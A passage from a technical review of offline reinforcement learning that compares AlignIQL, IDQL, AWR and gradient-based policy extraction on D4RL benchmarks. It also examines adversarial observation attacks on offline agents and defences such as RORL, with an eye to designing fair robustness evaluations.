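| AntMaze medium-play | − | 80.5 | 85.0 | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| AntMaze medium-diverse | − | 85.5 | 74.4 | 84.8 | 70.0 |
| AntMaze large-play | + | 65.2 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 39.6 |
| AntMaze large-diverse | + | 66.4 | 58.4 | 67.9 | 47.5 |
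| AntMaze average | mixed | 79.1 | 74.4 | 79.1 | 63.0 |
| Locomotion average | − | 75.7 | 78.0 | 82.1 | 76.9 |

AlignIQL leads IDQL by 4.7 points on AntMaze only when compared with the rerun of IDQL. IDQL's published average is 79.1, the same as AlignIQL's. The rerun may have scored lower because of its batch size. The AlignIQL paper gives 512 as the setting shared with IDQL, but the IDQL paper lists 1,024 for the diffusion model and reports that larger batches helped on AntMaze.

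The sign of $\eta$ matters even more for reading the table. Because the choice is greedy, AlignIQL takes the candidate whose $Q$ is closest to $V$ when $\eta$ is positive, and follows IDQL's highest-$Q$ rule when it is negative. He et al. attribute the lack of a gain on locomotion to already saturated scores, but the weights could not have made any difference there because AlignIQL uses the same rule as IDQL.

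These datasets show how much scores can differ between two implementations of the same rule. Nearly all of the locomotion gap comes from Hopper medium-replay (74.8 for AlignIQL, 86.2 for IDQL) and Walker2d medium-replay (76.5 and 85.1). On the two medium AntMaze datasets, where both methods also used the same rule, AlignIQL is 4.5 points behind on one and 11.1 ahead on the other. The number of candidates may have differed between the methods, and the rest is training noise or unreported settings. Where AlignIQL did use squared advantages, it leads the rerun by 1.4 to 8.0 points, and its difference from the published IDQL scores ranges from −1.5 to +2.2. These differences are all within the range found between implementations of the same rule.

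Tuning also favoured AlignIQL. He and colleagues picked the sign of $\eta$ separately for each dataset, and the number of candidates $N$ in their settings (16, 64 or 256) also varies between datasets. That allows six combinations per dataset. If all six were equally good, and each average had an independent standard error of 2.5 points, the best would come out about 3 points too high by chance.

An appendix table reports results with $\eta$ fixed in advance, at 1 for AntMaze and −1 for locomotion, which removes this advantage. It also covers AlignIQL-hard, the strict version.

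| Method | Tasks | $N=16$ | $N=64$ | $N=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignIQL, $\eta=1$ | AntMaze | 65.8 | 70.2 | 70.7 |
| AlignIQL, $\eta=-1$ | Locomotion | 73.2 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
| AlignIQL-hard | AntMaze | 54.2 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| AlignIQL-hard | Locomotion | 69.7 | 71.0 | 71.5 |

When AlignIQL uses squared advantages on every AntMaze dataset, it scores below even the rerun of IDQL. At $N=64$, the two large-maze datasets have the same settings as in the main results. If He and colleagues used the same runs for both tables, the whole drop comes from the other four datasets, which lose about 13 points on average. AlignIQL still beats IQL's 63.0, but it also has a diffusion model, which could explain the improvement even if the weights contribute nothing.

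AlignIQL-hard scores below plain IQL on both groups of tasks, although it is the only one of these algorithms that tries to impose consistency exactly. He et al. say that they tuned it very little, and its multipliers are hard to train. Greedy choice probably lowers the scores further, because wherever the multiplier network gets the sign wrong, the agent takes the candidate with the *lowest* $Q$. The result therefore doesn't refute consistency as a goal, but neither it nor AlignIQL's other benchmark scores provide evidence that consistency raises the return.

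### Changing only the sign of eta

One experiment in the AlignIQL paper is much better controlled. On AntMaze, it changed only $\eta$, from 1 to −1, and kept the networks and all other settings the same, again with 10 seeds. The agent with $\eta=1$ reached good scores sooner and did not lose much at $N=256$, where the agent that took the highest $Q$ did poorly. The paper attributes the poor scores to the highest-$Q$ rule picking overestimated actions from outside the data.

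That explanation fits the theory, and a rough calculation shows how much $N$ could matter. Suppose one sample in 200 is an outlier with an inflated $Q$. An agent that takes the highest $Q$ would pick an outlier whenever the candidates include at least one, which happens 8 percent of the time for $N=16$, 27 percent for $N=64$ and 72 percent for $N=256$.

He and colleagues go further and take the result as confirmation that a correctly aligned policy performs better. But their theory does not predict which sign is the aligned one. They used the scores to decide, so the same scores can't confirm the prediction. The result supports the narrower claim that, with many candidates, a rule that ignores extreme values of $Q$ can be safer than one that favors them.

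The IDQL group, by contrast, had largely solved this problem with a residual network. AlignIQL uses the same type of network, so the architecture doesn't explain the disagreement. Batch size might, since the IDQL group found that larger batches produced fewer outliers, and He and colleagues trained their diffusion model with batches half as large. If so, the highest-$Q$ rule fails when the behaviour model is poor and $N$ is large, and works well otherwise. He and colleagues' choice of $\eta=-1$ for the medium mazes, with $N$ at 64 and 16, is consistent with this.

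### Mixed results on the Adroit hand

For the Adroit tasks, He and colleagues report AlignIQL once with $\eta$ fixed at 1 and once with the better of the two signs. The figures after ± are the reported spreads.

| Dataset | IQL | IDQL | AlignIQL, $\eta=1$ | AlignIQL, better sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pen-human | 71.5 | 70.7 ± 8.4 | 76.0 ± 4.8 | 76.0 ± 4.8 |
| hammer-human | 1.4 | 2.8 ± 0.8 | 2.0 ± 0.7 | 2.7 ± 1.2 |
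| door-human | 4.3 | 5.2 ± 1.3 | 6.0 ± 3.6 | 7.3 ± 4.9 |
| relocate-human | 0.1 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.28 ± 0.34 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
| pen-expert | 111.7 | 132.9 ± 4.5 | 116.0 ± 4.3 | 139.2 ± 6.5 |
| hammer-expert | 116.3 | 126.5 ± 0.7 | 124.7 ± 1.9 | 124.7 ± 1.9 |
| door-expert | 103.8 | 105.0 ± 0.1 | 104.6 ± 0.5 | 105.2 ± 0.2 |
| relocate-expert | 102.7 | 108.3 ± 1.3 | 106.0 ± 1.5 | 107.7 ± 2.7 |

He and colleagues single out relocate-human as a task where AlignIQL significantly outperforms IDQL. AlignIQL scores 0.28 and IDQL 0.09 on a scale where 100 is an expert, so both fail at the task, and AlignIQL's spread is larger than its score. The pen-human result is more interesting, but the spreads overlap there too. On all four expert datasets, IDQL scores higher than AlignIQL with $\eta=1$.

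The last two columns provide a second test of the sign of $\eta$. Where the better sign beats $\eta=1$, it must be $\eta=-1$, the highest-$Q$ rule. This happens on six of the eight datasets, with a difference of 23 points on pen-expert. So $\eta=1$, which did better in the AntMaze experiment, does worse on most of the Adroit datasets.

The expectile may be the reason. He and colleagues used $\tau=0.7$ on Adroit rather than the 0.9 used on AntMaze, and in the four-action state the lower value made squared weights favour the action worth 2 over the one worth 4. Scores for both signs at several values of $\tau$ would show whether the expectile is responsible, but the paper doesn't include them.

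The paper says that both methods took the action with the largest weight in this comparison, but IDQL's expectile weights are equal for all candidates above $V$. If He and colleagues ran IDQL as they describe it, the agent picked among those candidates regardless of their $Q$ values. That would have handicapped IDQL, which would make IDQL's lead on the expert datasets more convincing.

### When the agent collects its own data

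All of these experiments used fixed datasets. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) studies batch online learning, in which a robot acts with a frozen policy, adds the recorded attempts to its dataset, retrains offline and repeats. The paper's "explicit" extraction is AWR. Its "implicit" extraction samples several actions and takes the one with the highest $Q$, as IDQL does, so "implicit" here does not refer to the implicit policy of the IDQL paper. Both versions used IQL's value losses.

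The experiments covered six simulated manipulation tasks, such as lifting an object, stacking and threading. Each robot started from 5 to 100 demonstrations, enough for a success rate between 30 and 65 percent, and went through 10 to 20 rounds of 200 attempts. Before the first round, AWR had a better policy than choosing among candidates on nearly every task. By the end, choosing among candidates was far ahead, and AWR had not improved on any task. The results average three seeds with 100 trials each, which is few for ranking methods that perform similarly but enough to show a difference in direction that holds across six tasks.

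Dong and colleagues suggest that new data shift the distribution of actions and that a policy trained with AWR adjusts less well to the shift. AWR could also do worse because it concentrates the policy on actions that already look good, so the robot's next attempts give $Q$ less variety to learn from. Under the other method, the behaviour model keeps imitating all the data, and selection happens only among its samples.

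AWR's initial lead seems to contradict the IDQL paper, in which a single sample from an AWR-weighted diffusion model usually did worse than choosing among candidates by $Q$. The starting data probably explain the difference. Most tasks start with a few dozen demonstrations and almost no failures, which provide little basis for ranking new actions by $Q$. AWR evaluates $Q$ only at recorded actions during training, whereas choosing among candidates depends on $Q$ at untried actions. After thousands of attempts, many of them failures, $Q$ ranks such actions more accurately.

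Dong and colleagues also separated the effect of how the action is chosen from the effect of the policy type, whereas comparing IQL with IDQL changes both at once. They sampled candidate actions from a Gaussian policy and took the one with the highest $Q$. This did significantly better than a Gaussian policy with AWR but considerably worse than a diffusion model with the same choice rule. Both changes in IDQL therefore appear to matter, at least in this setting.

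A real robot arm that had to hang a roll of tape on a hook gives a further clue. Starting from five demonstrations, the group's method improved success by 30 percent in three rounds of 30 attempts. A variant that trained $Q$ on 90 attempts but drew its candidates from a policy trained only on the five demonstrations did worst. A good $Q$ is of limited use when the behaviour model proposes too few good actions. (This test had no AWR version.)

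### Weighting and sampling in the same agent

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found AWR weights unnecessary once the agent chooses actions by $Q$. In *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026) found one case where AWR weights and choosing by $Q$ work better together, and another where both do harm. Their agent has two levels. A high-level policy picks an intermediate target, such as a point two metres away, and a low-level policy picks the joint torques to reach it. Each level has its own $Q$ and $V$, trained with IQL's losses on a fixed dataset.

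At the high level, they fit a generative model with AWR weights, sample several targets from it and take the one with the highest $Q$. The weights are needed because many training examples pair a state with a randomly chosen final goal that is unrelated to the recorded behaviour, so a model trained by plain imitation learns to ignore goals. Weighting by advantage restores the connection between behaviour and goal, which improves the sampled targets. D4RL's locomotion tasks have no such mismatch, which may be why weights seemed unnecessary in the IDQL experiments.

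At the low level, Wibault and colleagues use plain imitation. Weighting and sampling both made this level worse, and they give two reasons: the agent exploited errors in $Q$, and the weights reduced the effective batch size. The second effect is easy to calculate. For weights $w_i$, a batch carries about as much information as

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

equally weighted examples. In the four-action state with exponential weights and $\beta=1$, this comes to 35 percent of the batch, so 256 examples count for about 91. The loss is worth accepting if the weights remove bad data. It is a poor trade if most recorded actions already suit the target, as they do at the low level, where almost every training target is a state that the recorded trajectory went on to reach.

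### Following the gradient of Q

Neither AWR nor candidate sampling can do much in a state where all the recorded actions are poor. A third method trains the policy to raise $Q$ directly, with a penalty for leaving the data:

$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,\pi_\phi(s)) + \alpha\log\pi_\phi(a|s)\big],$$

where $\pi_\phi(s)$ is the policy's mean action and a larger $\alpha$ keeps it closer to the recorded ones. The gradient of $Q$ with respect to the action tells the network which way to move.

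Suppose that the recorded torques in a state lie between 0.2 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.3, and that $Q$ peaks at 0.7. The mean of a Gaussian fitted with AWR is a weighted average of recorded torques, so no $\beta$ can push it past 0.4. If $Q$ falls with the squared distance from 0.7, and the penalty grows equally fast with the squared distance from the recorded mean, the gradient method converges to 0.5. This improves the policy if the peak is real, but if the peak is an error in a region without data, the gradient method moves the policy towards that error and AWR would be safer.

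Park, Frans and colleagues compared all three kinds of extraction in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024). They studied value learning, policy extraction and generalisation to new states separately, because disappointing results in offline learning are usually attributed to an inaccurate value function. The choice of extraction method often affected performance more than the choice of value loss. AWR in particular did not make full use of the learned values, and replacing it with the gradient method often improved performance substantially.

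The gradient method can beat AWR even with a Gaussian policy, because it uses information about how $Q$ changes between recorded actions, which AWR discards. This conflicts with a simple reading of the IDQL results, that the way to fix AWR's weakness is to use a more expressive policy. It is consistent with AWR's early lead in the robot experiments, where AWR was compared with candidate sampling on a tiny dataset.

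Better extraction is not always enough. Wibault and colleagues ran IQL with the gradient method as a baseline on their hardest goal-reaching tasks. It solved one puzzle task every time but never reached the goal in a giant ant maze, where most of the two-level agents succeeded in more than half of their attempts. Those agents differ from the baseline in much more than extraction, but the failure suggests that over very long distances the values themselves, or the lack of intermediate targets, can still prevent success.

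Park and colleagues' other main finding is that poor actions in states outside the dataset often limited performance more than poor actions in familiar states. An agent reaches these unfamiliar states when its actions differ slightly from the recorded ones. Data that covered more states improved performance, even when the policies that collected it were worse, and so did using the learned values to adjust the policy at test time.

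Benchmark scores with true states therefore depend on both the ability to pick a good action where there are data and the ability to cope where there are none. None of the comparisons between AlignIQL and IDQL measures these abilities separately, so a higher score does not show which one improved.

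## Experiments with false states at decision time

Policy-value consistency might also help an agent that observes a false state, but the first version of the AlignIQL paper doesn't test this. He and colleagues call AlignIQL robust because it is less sensitive to its settings than IDQL and does well on tasks with sparse rewards. As training continues on AntMaze, AlignIQL's scores with 16, 64 and 256 candidates converge to about the same value. This is weakly encouraging, since a rule that is unaffected by inflated $Q$ values among many candidates may also be unaffected by some that a false state produces. But the AntMaze test computed $V$ from the true state, and a false state can distort $V$ as well as $Q$.

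### What a robustness gain for AlignIQL would mean

Researchers also use "robustness" for how an agent copes with attacks or bad data. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) divides the field into test-time robustness, where the agent is trained on clean data and then exposed to attacks or noise, and training-time robustness, where the agent is trained on corrupted data and evaluated under clean conditions. A gain for AlignIQL on corrupted training data would show that it copes better with badly learned values, but would not be evidence about false observations.

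If AlignIQL outperformed IDQL in a test with false observations, the gain could come from the squared advantage only if $\eta$ were positive, because both methods follow the same rule when $\eta$ is negative. If AlignIQL outperformed plain IQL, the cause would be unclear whatever the sign of $\eta$, because AlignIQL also replaces the Gaussian policy with a diffusion model.

### Four attacks on offline agents

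Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024) attacked three offline algorithms in *Towards Robust Policy*. Their attacks are much easier to examine, though none of the three algorithms is IQL. TD3+BC trains a deterministic policy to raise $Q$, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), in its original 2019 form, samples candidate actions from a generative model of the behaviour policy, adjusts them with a small network, and takes the one with the highest $Q$. BCQ is therefore the closest of the three to IDQL, although its generative model is a variational autoencoder instead of a diffusion model.

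The simplest of the four attacks adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $\epsilon = 0.05$ to each coordinate of the state. Unless the attacker clips this noise, nearly a third of the coordinates shift by more than $\epsilon$.

The other three attacks search for a harmful $\hat s$ by projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how its objective changes with each coordinate of the observation, moves the observation a small step in the harmful direction, and pulls it back if it leaves the allowed box. Nguyen and colleagues used five steps of 0.01. These are just enough to get from $s$ to a corner of the box, and only if no coordinate reverses direction, so the search is fairly light.

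The actor attack is the maximal-action-difference attack, with KL divergence as the measure of difference. For a Gaussian policy with mean $\pi(s)$ and a fixed covariance matrix $\Sigma$, that amounts to

$$\hat s = \arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\big(\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1}\big(\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\big),$$

so the attack moves the mean action as far as it can, measured relative to the policy's spread. At $\hat s = s$ the distance is zero and so is its gradient, which means that the search has to start from a slightly shifted point.

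The critic attack minimises $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$ with the agent's own $Q$. Because an offline $Q$ may be poor, the robust critic attack first trains a new one. The attacker runs the finished agent in the test environment, records up to 10,000 transitions, and fits $Q_R$ to them by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r+\gamma Q_R(s',a')-Q_R(s,a))^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\hat a\in B(a)}\big(Q_R(s,\hat a)-Q_R(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

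This is the Robust Sarsa attack of Zhang and colleagues, with a SARSA loss and a smoothness penalty. The budget of 10,000 transitions is small, about ten full episodes of a robot that doesn't fall.

An attacker of IQL would have another reason to train $Q_R$. Even if IQL's own $Q$ is accurate, it gives the value of the implicit policy, which generally differs from the extracted policy being attacked.

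### How far the scores fell

Nguyen and colleagues trained each algorithm with five seeds on the expert, medium-expert and medium-replay datasets. The table gives the algorithms' normalised scores on Walker2d, combined over the three datasets. Each figure is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs.

| Algorithm | No attack | Random | Actor | Critic | Robust critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
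| TD3+BC | 73.5 | 73.0 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 48.2 |
| CQL | 55.8 | 54.9 | 42.9 | 36.7 | 13.8 |
| BCQ | 49.8 | 48.7 | 41.8 | 17.2 | 16.1 |

CQL's apparent robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack. It loses 34 percent of its score under the critic attack, the smallest loss of the three agents, but 75 percent under the robust critic attack, the largest. A researcher who attacked each agent only with its own critic would have concluded that CQL was the most robust. Presumably CQL's critic guides the attacker's search poorly, which makes the agent look more robust than it is.

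The BCQ results are the closest evidence here on choosing among candidate actions. BCQ loses about two thirds of its score under either critic attack, so sampling candidates from a model of the data and ranking them by $Q$ evidently doesn't protect an agent by itself. The actor attack lowers BCQ's score by only 16 percent, but that number may be too low, because Nguyen and colleagues write the agent's action as $\pi(\hat s)$ for all three algorithms and don't explain how the attack's search handles BCQ's sampling and ranking.

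Walker2d is also an easy case for TD3+BC. Across all three robots and all three datasets, TD3+BC's interquartile mean score falls from 87 to 71 under random noise, 53 under the actor attack, 37 under the critic attack and 32 under the robust critic attack. Most of the drop under random noise comes from HalfCheetah. An agent trained on expert HalfCheetah data scores 102.7 without an attack and 62.4 with random noise, while the scores of the Hopper and Walker2d agents trained on expert data barely change.

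Nguyen and colleagues rank the robust critic attack as the strongest, but by the ordinary means in their appendix, the critic attack is slightly stronger, at 40.2 against 43.8. On expert Hopper data, the critic attack lowers the score from 112.3 to 79.3, while the robust critic attack lowers it only to 102.4. A likely reason is that ten episodes of nearly perfect running contain few bad actions, so $Q_R$ can't be used to identify which actions would make the robot fall. Since neither attack is always stronger, a robustness score should come from whichever one lowers the score more.

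Some attacks do not lower the score. On medium-replay Walker2d data, TD3+BC scores 22.4 without an attack and 24.3 under the actor attack. The difference is within the spread between seeds, but it is consistent with the point that a large change to an action does not necessarily make it worse.

### How much the defences recovered

Nguyen and colleagues then added two defences to TD3+BC, the only algorithm they tried to protect. During training, an attack produces a false version $\hat s$ of each recorded state, and an extra loss penalises the network for responding to the difference. The actor defence adds

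$$\lambda_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi(\hat s)-\pi(s))^2\big]$$

to the policy's loss, and the critic defence adds

$$\lambda_Q\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(\hat s,a)-Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

to the loss for $Q$, in the hope that a smoother $Q$ will train a smoother policy.

Averaged over tasks and attacks, the interquartile mean rises from 53 to 57 with the actor defence and to 55 with the critic defence. The paper describes these as improvements of 11 and 10 percent, but the ratios it prints come to about 8 and 4 percent. The undefended agent scores 87 without an attack, so the actor defence recovers roughly an eighth of the score lost to the attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tried five strengths for each penalty and reported the best results, which probably makes the defences look slightly more effective than they are.

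Averaging the appendix scores over all nine datasets shows where the gains come from:

| Agent | No attack | Random | Actor | Critic | Robust critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 77.8 | 69.5 | 58.2 | 40.2 | 43.8 |
| With actor defence | 76.2 | 69.6 | 63.0 | 46.7 | 43.5 |
| With critic defence | 77.0 | 68.4 | 57.4 | 44.7 | 44.8 |

The actor defence gains 4.8 points against the actor attack and 6.4 against the critic attack. It gains nothing against the robust critic attack, where the attacker trains a new $Q$ after the defence is in place. This may be because the defence works partly by making the agent's own critic less useful to the attacker. TD3+BC's critic uses the policy's next action in its targets, so smoothing the policy also changes $Q$.

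The data are too noisy to settle this. On medium-expert Hopper data, the undefended agent averages 54.2 under the robust critic attack, with a standard deviation of 44.5 across five seeds. The standard error is therefore about 20 points, so differences of a few points in the last column are uninformative.

The defences also have drawbacks. On medium-expert HalfCheetah data, the actor defence lowers the score from 91.9 to 66.9 when there is no attack. On expert Walker2d data, the critic defence makes the agent more vulnerable to the critic attack, lowering its score under that attack from 67.3 to 48.3. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the critic defence needs data that are varied and high in return, which would explain why it helped mainly on the medium-expert datasets. Training time rises from 3.05 hours to 4.55 with the actor defence and to 5.56 with the critic defence.

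### What the comparisons isolate

None of these results apply directly to exponential or squared-advantage weighting. TD3+BC, CQL and BCQ differ in how they learn values, represent policies and choose actions, so a gap between their results has at least three possible causes. Even comparing TD3+BC with and without the actor defence does not isolate the policy's effect, because the defence also changes the critic through its targets.

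IQL allows cleaner tests because policy extraction doesn't affect $Q$ or $V$. The last three rows of this table describe comparisons that a researcher could make with one set of trained value networks.

| Comparison under attack | What differs between the agents |
|---|---|
| TD3+BC, CQL and BCQ | Value learning, policy type and choice of action |
| TD3+BC with and without actor defence | Policy loss and, through the targets, $Q$ |
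| IQL with a Gaussian AWR policy, and IDQL | Policy type and choice of action |
| IDQL (highest $Q$) and AlignIQL with $\eta=1$, same diffusion model and $N$ | Choice of action only |
| IDQL (highest $Q$) and AlignIQL with $\eta=-1$, same diffusion model and $N$ | Nothing |

The comparison in the last row is a control. Any difference in score between those two agents must come from chance or an error in the code, so it shows how large a difference has to be before it means anything.

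To separate the effect of the policy type from that of how actions are chosen, a researcher could add an agent that samples candidate actions from the Gaussian policy and takes the one with the highest $Q$, as Dong and colleagues did with true states. If an attack reduces performance equally for this agent and IDQL, but less for the plain AWR policy, the vulnerability comes from ranking actions by $Q$. If only IDQL's performance drops a lot, the diffusion model is the more likely cause.

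### Why a standard attack may miss decision-time weighting

These comparisons are fair only if the attack works equally well on every agent. The actor attack relies on the policy network outputting a mean action, which the attacker can shift. A diffusion model doesn't output a mean, and the average of its samples can poorly represent the actions the agent takes.

The two-torque task from the theory of false states illustrates the problem. A torque of +1 is worth $x$ and a torque of −1 is worth $-x$. Suppose the true state is $x = 0.03$ and the behaviour model proposes both torques for every observation. The agent takes the torque with the higher $Q$, so it correctly chooses +1 when it observes the true state, but it would choose −1 if it observed any negative number.

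An attack on the mean of the proposals fails because the mean is 0 for every observation. An attack that differentiates through the chosen action also fails, because the agent chooses +1 for every positive observation. The gradient near 0.03 is therefore zero, and the search stays where it started. The agent looks robust to both attacks, although shifting the observation by 0.04 would make it take the wrong action. Researchers who attack image classifiers call this gradient masking.

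The attacker can fix the problem by replacing the hard choice with a soft one during the search. If it assumes that the agent picks each torque with probability proportional to $\exp(\kappa Q)$, the expected torque is $\tanh(\kappa\hat x)$, which changes smoothly with the observation $\hat x$. Each step of 0.01 now lowers $\hat x$, which reaches −0.01 after four steps. The real agent, which still makes the hard choice, then takes the wrong torque.

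In a real diffusion model, the candidates also change with the observation, so the gradient is rarely zero. But the gradient still doesn't capture a switch from one candidate to another, which may matter far more than the small change in the currently selected candidate.

### What an adaptive attack would have to target

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs for the particular agent, with knowledge of how it chooses. For greedy choice among $N$ diffusion samples, a suitable objective is

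$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sum_{i=1}^N p_i\,Q_R(s,a_i)\Big], \qquad p_i \propto \exp\big(\kappa\,g(\hat s,a_i)\big),$$

where $z$ is the random noise from which the diffusion model produces the candidates $a_i$, given $\hat s$. For IDQL's highest-$Q$ rule, $g$ is $Q(\hat s,a)$. For AlignIQL with a positive $\eta$ it is $-(Q(\hat s,a)-V(\hat s))^2$. Raising $\kappa$ brings the soft choice closer to the agent's real one. The agent's own networks receive the false state and determine which candidate it will take, while the attacker's $Q_R$ judges that candidate in the true state.

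With this objective, the search can find false states that cause harm through any network that receives them, including the diffusion model. An attack on the ranking alone could miss an agent's main weakness if it lies in the behaviour model.

The average over $z$ is there because the agent draws new noise at every decision. An $\hat s$ that works for one set of candidates may do nothing for the next. This makes the attack expensive. He and colleagues use five denoising steps, so with 64 candidates, 20 noise draws and five search steps, the attacker needs

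$$5\times 64\times 20\times 5 = 32{,}000$$

evaluations of the diffusion network for a single decision, before counting the work of computing gradients. A deterministic policy needs about five. If a researcher gives both attacks the same computing budget, the diffusion agent may look more robust simply because it is slower to attack.

If the attacker fits $Q_R$ only to actions that the agent took, $Q_R$ will be unreliable for the rejected candidates, which are the actions that the attack tries to bring about. Recording some episodes in which the agent takes a random candidate would help.

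The attacker should also repeat the search for each weighting. False states found for IDQL may do little to AlignIQL with $\eta=1$, whose choice depends on $V$, and the result would then favour AlignIQL only because the attack was designed for IDQL. Reusing false states is still a good way to check the search. If those found for IDQL hurt AlignIQL more than those found for AlignIQL itself, the search for AlignIQL has failed. A search has also failed if random noise does more damage than the attack, or if a much larger $\epsilon$ makes no difference.

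Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary avoids most of these difficulties, since it needs no gradients and treats the whole agent as part of its environment. But it needs many episodes, and each one is slow with a diffusion policy. Running it on even one or two tasks would show whether a gradient attack had missed a large weakness in the agent.

### When the action is false instead

Even when an agent observes the true state and chooses a good action, the robot may execute a different one. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) simulates faulty joints by adding random and adversarial changes to the torques of legged robots, and finds offline methods more vulnerable than online ones. It doesn't single out policy extraction as the cause. A defence against false observations may not help here, because $Q$, $V$ and the behaviour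 model all receive the correct state. The harm depends on how quickly the value falls around the chosen action. If one action is worth 4 but its neighbours are worth 0, and another is worth 3.5 with neighbours worth 3.4, the highest-$Q$ rule takes the first, and a small torque error then loses almost all of that value. Weighting by the squared advantage doesn't solve this either, since an action's weight depends on its own value and not on the values of its neighbours.

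## Experiments that smooth the policy or clean the observed state

Zhang and colleagues bound an agent's loss by how much its actions change between nearby states, regardless of how the agent weights those actions. This suggests a rival view that robustness comes mainly from smooth networks or a good estimate of the true state, and that the choice between exponential and squared-advantage weights matters much less. RORL smooths the networks during offline training, while DMBP cleans each observation before a trained agent acts on it.

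### RORL: smooth networks and lower values nearby

In *RORL* (2022), Yang, Bai and colleagues began by attacking conservative Q-learning (CQL) and found that small shifts in the observed state changed its $Q$ abruptly. A smoothing penalty made CQL more robust, but smoothing is risky offline because forcing $Q$ to be similar in neighbouring states can spread high values into states that the data don't cover.

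RORL therefore combines smoothing with pessimism. It starts from soft actor-critic with ten $Q$ networks (SAC-10), whose policy raises the lowest of the ten estimates. For each recorded pair $(s,a)$ it samples 10 or 20 false states $\hat s$ from a small box around $s$ and adds three penalties:

1. The $Q$ penalty compares the same action in both states. With $\delta = Q(\hat s,a) - Q(s,a)$, the cost is $0.8\,\delta^2$ if $\delta$ is positive and $0.2\,\delta^2$ if it is negative, and training uses the sampled $\hat s$ with the highest cost. Overestimates therefore cost four times as much as underestimates, the reverse of IQL's expectile loss.
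2. The pessimism penalty lets the policy choose an action $\hat a$ in $\hat s$ and pulls each network towards $Q(\hat s,\hat a) - \lambda u(\hat s,\hat a)$, where $u$ is the standard deviation of the ten estimates. The target stays below the current estimate for as long as the networks disagree.
3. The policy penalty finds the sampled $\hat s$ that changes the action distribution most and penalises that change.

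Yang and colleagues attacked the agents with random noise, with the false state that changed the action most, and with the false state that led to the action with the lowest $Q$ in the true state. They ran the last two attacks in a weak version, which takes the worst of 50 random states, and a strong version, which follows the gradient for ten steps from each of 20 starting points. Each coordinate could shift by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table gives normalised scores on the "medium" datasets, averaged over attack sizes from 0 to 0.3 and over four seeds. EDAC also uses an ensemble of $Q$ networks, but without smoothing.

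| Robot and agent | Random | Action change, weak | Action change, strong | Lowest $Q$, weak | Lowest $Q$, strong | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RORL | 58.6 | 49.5 | 38.0 | 43.5 | 28.2 | 43.6 |
| HalfCheetah, EDAC | 59.2 | 44.5 | 33.0 | 38.1 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC-10 | 60.1 | 45.6 | 34.2 | 39.8 | 25.7 | 41.1 |
| Hopper, RORL | 84.8 | 78.4 | 53.9 | 51.5 | 34.7 | 60.7 |
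| Hopper, EDAC | 72.2 | 69.7 | 45.5 | 38.3 | 23.7 | 49.9 |
| Walker2d, RORL | 94.1 | 91.0 | 56.9 | 71.0 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| Walker2d, EDAC | 95.1 | 68.3 | 37.2 | 62.1 | 35.9 | 59.7 |
| Walker2d, RORL without policy penalty | 92.8 | 78.7 | 48.6 | 67.1 | 39.3 | 65.3 |
| Walker2d, RORL without $Q$ penalty | 92.7 | 91.1 | 57.3 | 62.2 | 40.2 | 68.7 |
| Walker2d, RORL without pessimism | 68.4 | 62.0 | 37.6 | 35.9 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

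RORL beats EDAC by 3.6 to 11.5 points on average, but smoothing accounts for only a small part of that. On HalfCheetah, Yang and colleagues switched the pessimism penalty off, so RORL's 2.5-point gain over SAC-10 comes from the two smoothing penalties alone. On Walker2d, removing the policy smoothing penalty lowers the score by 5.9 points and removing the $Q$ smoothing penalty lowers it by 2.5, while removing pessimism lowers it by 26.

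Much of that 26 is not resistance to attack, though. Removing pessimism already lowers the score by 25.7 points under random noise, which hardly hurts the full agent. With true states on this dataset, SAC-10 averages 46.7 with a standard deviation of 45.3, so pessimism mainly prevents failed training runs. It also helps under attack. Under the strong lowest-$Q$ attack, the full agent keeps 46 percent of its random-noise score, compared with 32 percent for the agent without pessimism.

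A smoother $Q$ also helps an attacker find more harmful perturbations. When Yang and colleagues used the same $Q$ functions to attack both agents, RORL's lead over EDAC on Walker2d grew from 37.3 to 51.2 points under the lowest-$Q$ attack at its largest size. EDAC had probably looked more robust than it was because its own $Q$ was a poor guide for the attack.

RORL also averages 85.7 over 15 locomotion datasets when the agent observes true states, against 82.9 for EDAC. But the agents in that benchmark were trained with shifts of at most 0.01, while those in the attack tests were trained with shifts of up to 0.07. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how much lower the more robust agents score when nobody attacks them.

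### Smoothing added to IQL

*RORL*'s appendix contains the most direct test for IQL. It adds the policy and $Q$ penalties, but not the pessimism, to IQL with its default settings, which include exponential weights. Robustness improved slightly on Walker2d and Hopper and hardly at all on HalfCheetah. On AntMaze with true states, smoothed IQL averaged 64.0, against a published 63.0 for plain IQL. It scored higher on the four smaller-maze datasets and lower on the two large ones. Adding both penalties to EDAC lowered its overall score under attack.

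These results don't support the strong form of the rival view, that smoothing alone accounts for most of the robustness. They also don't show that the weights matter more than smoothing, because the IQL test kept the weights fixed.

A fair test of both would need some care. Adding a policy penalty to advantage-weighted regression gives

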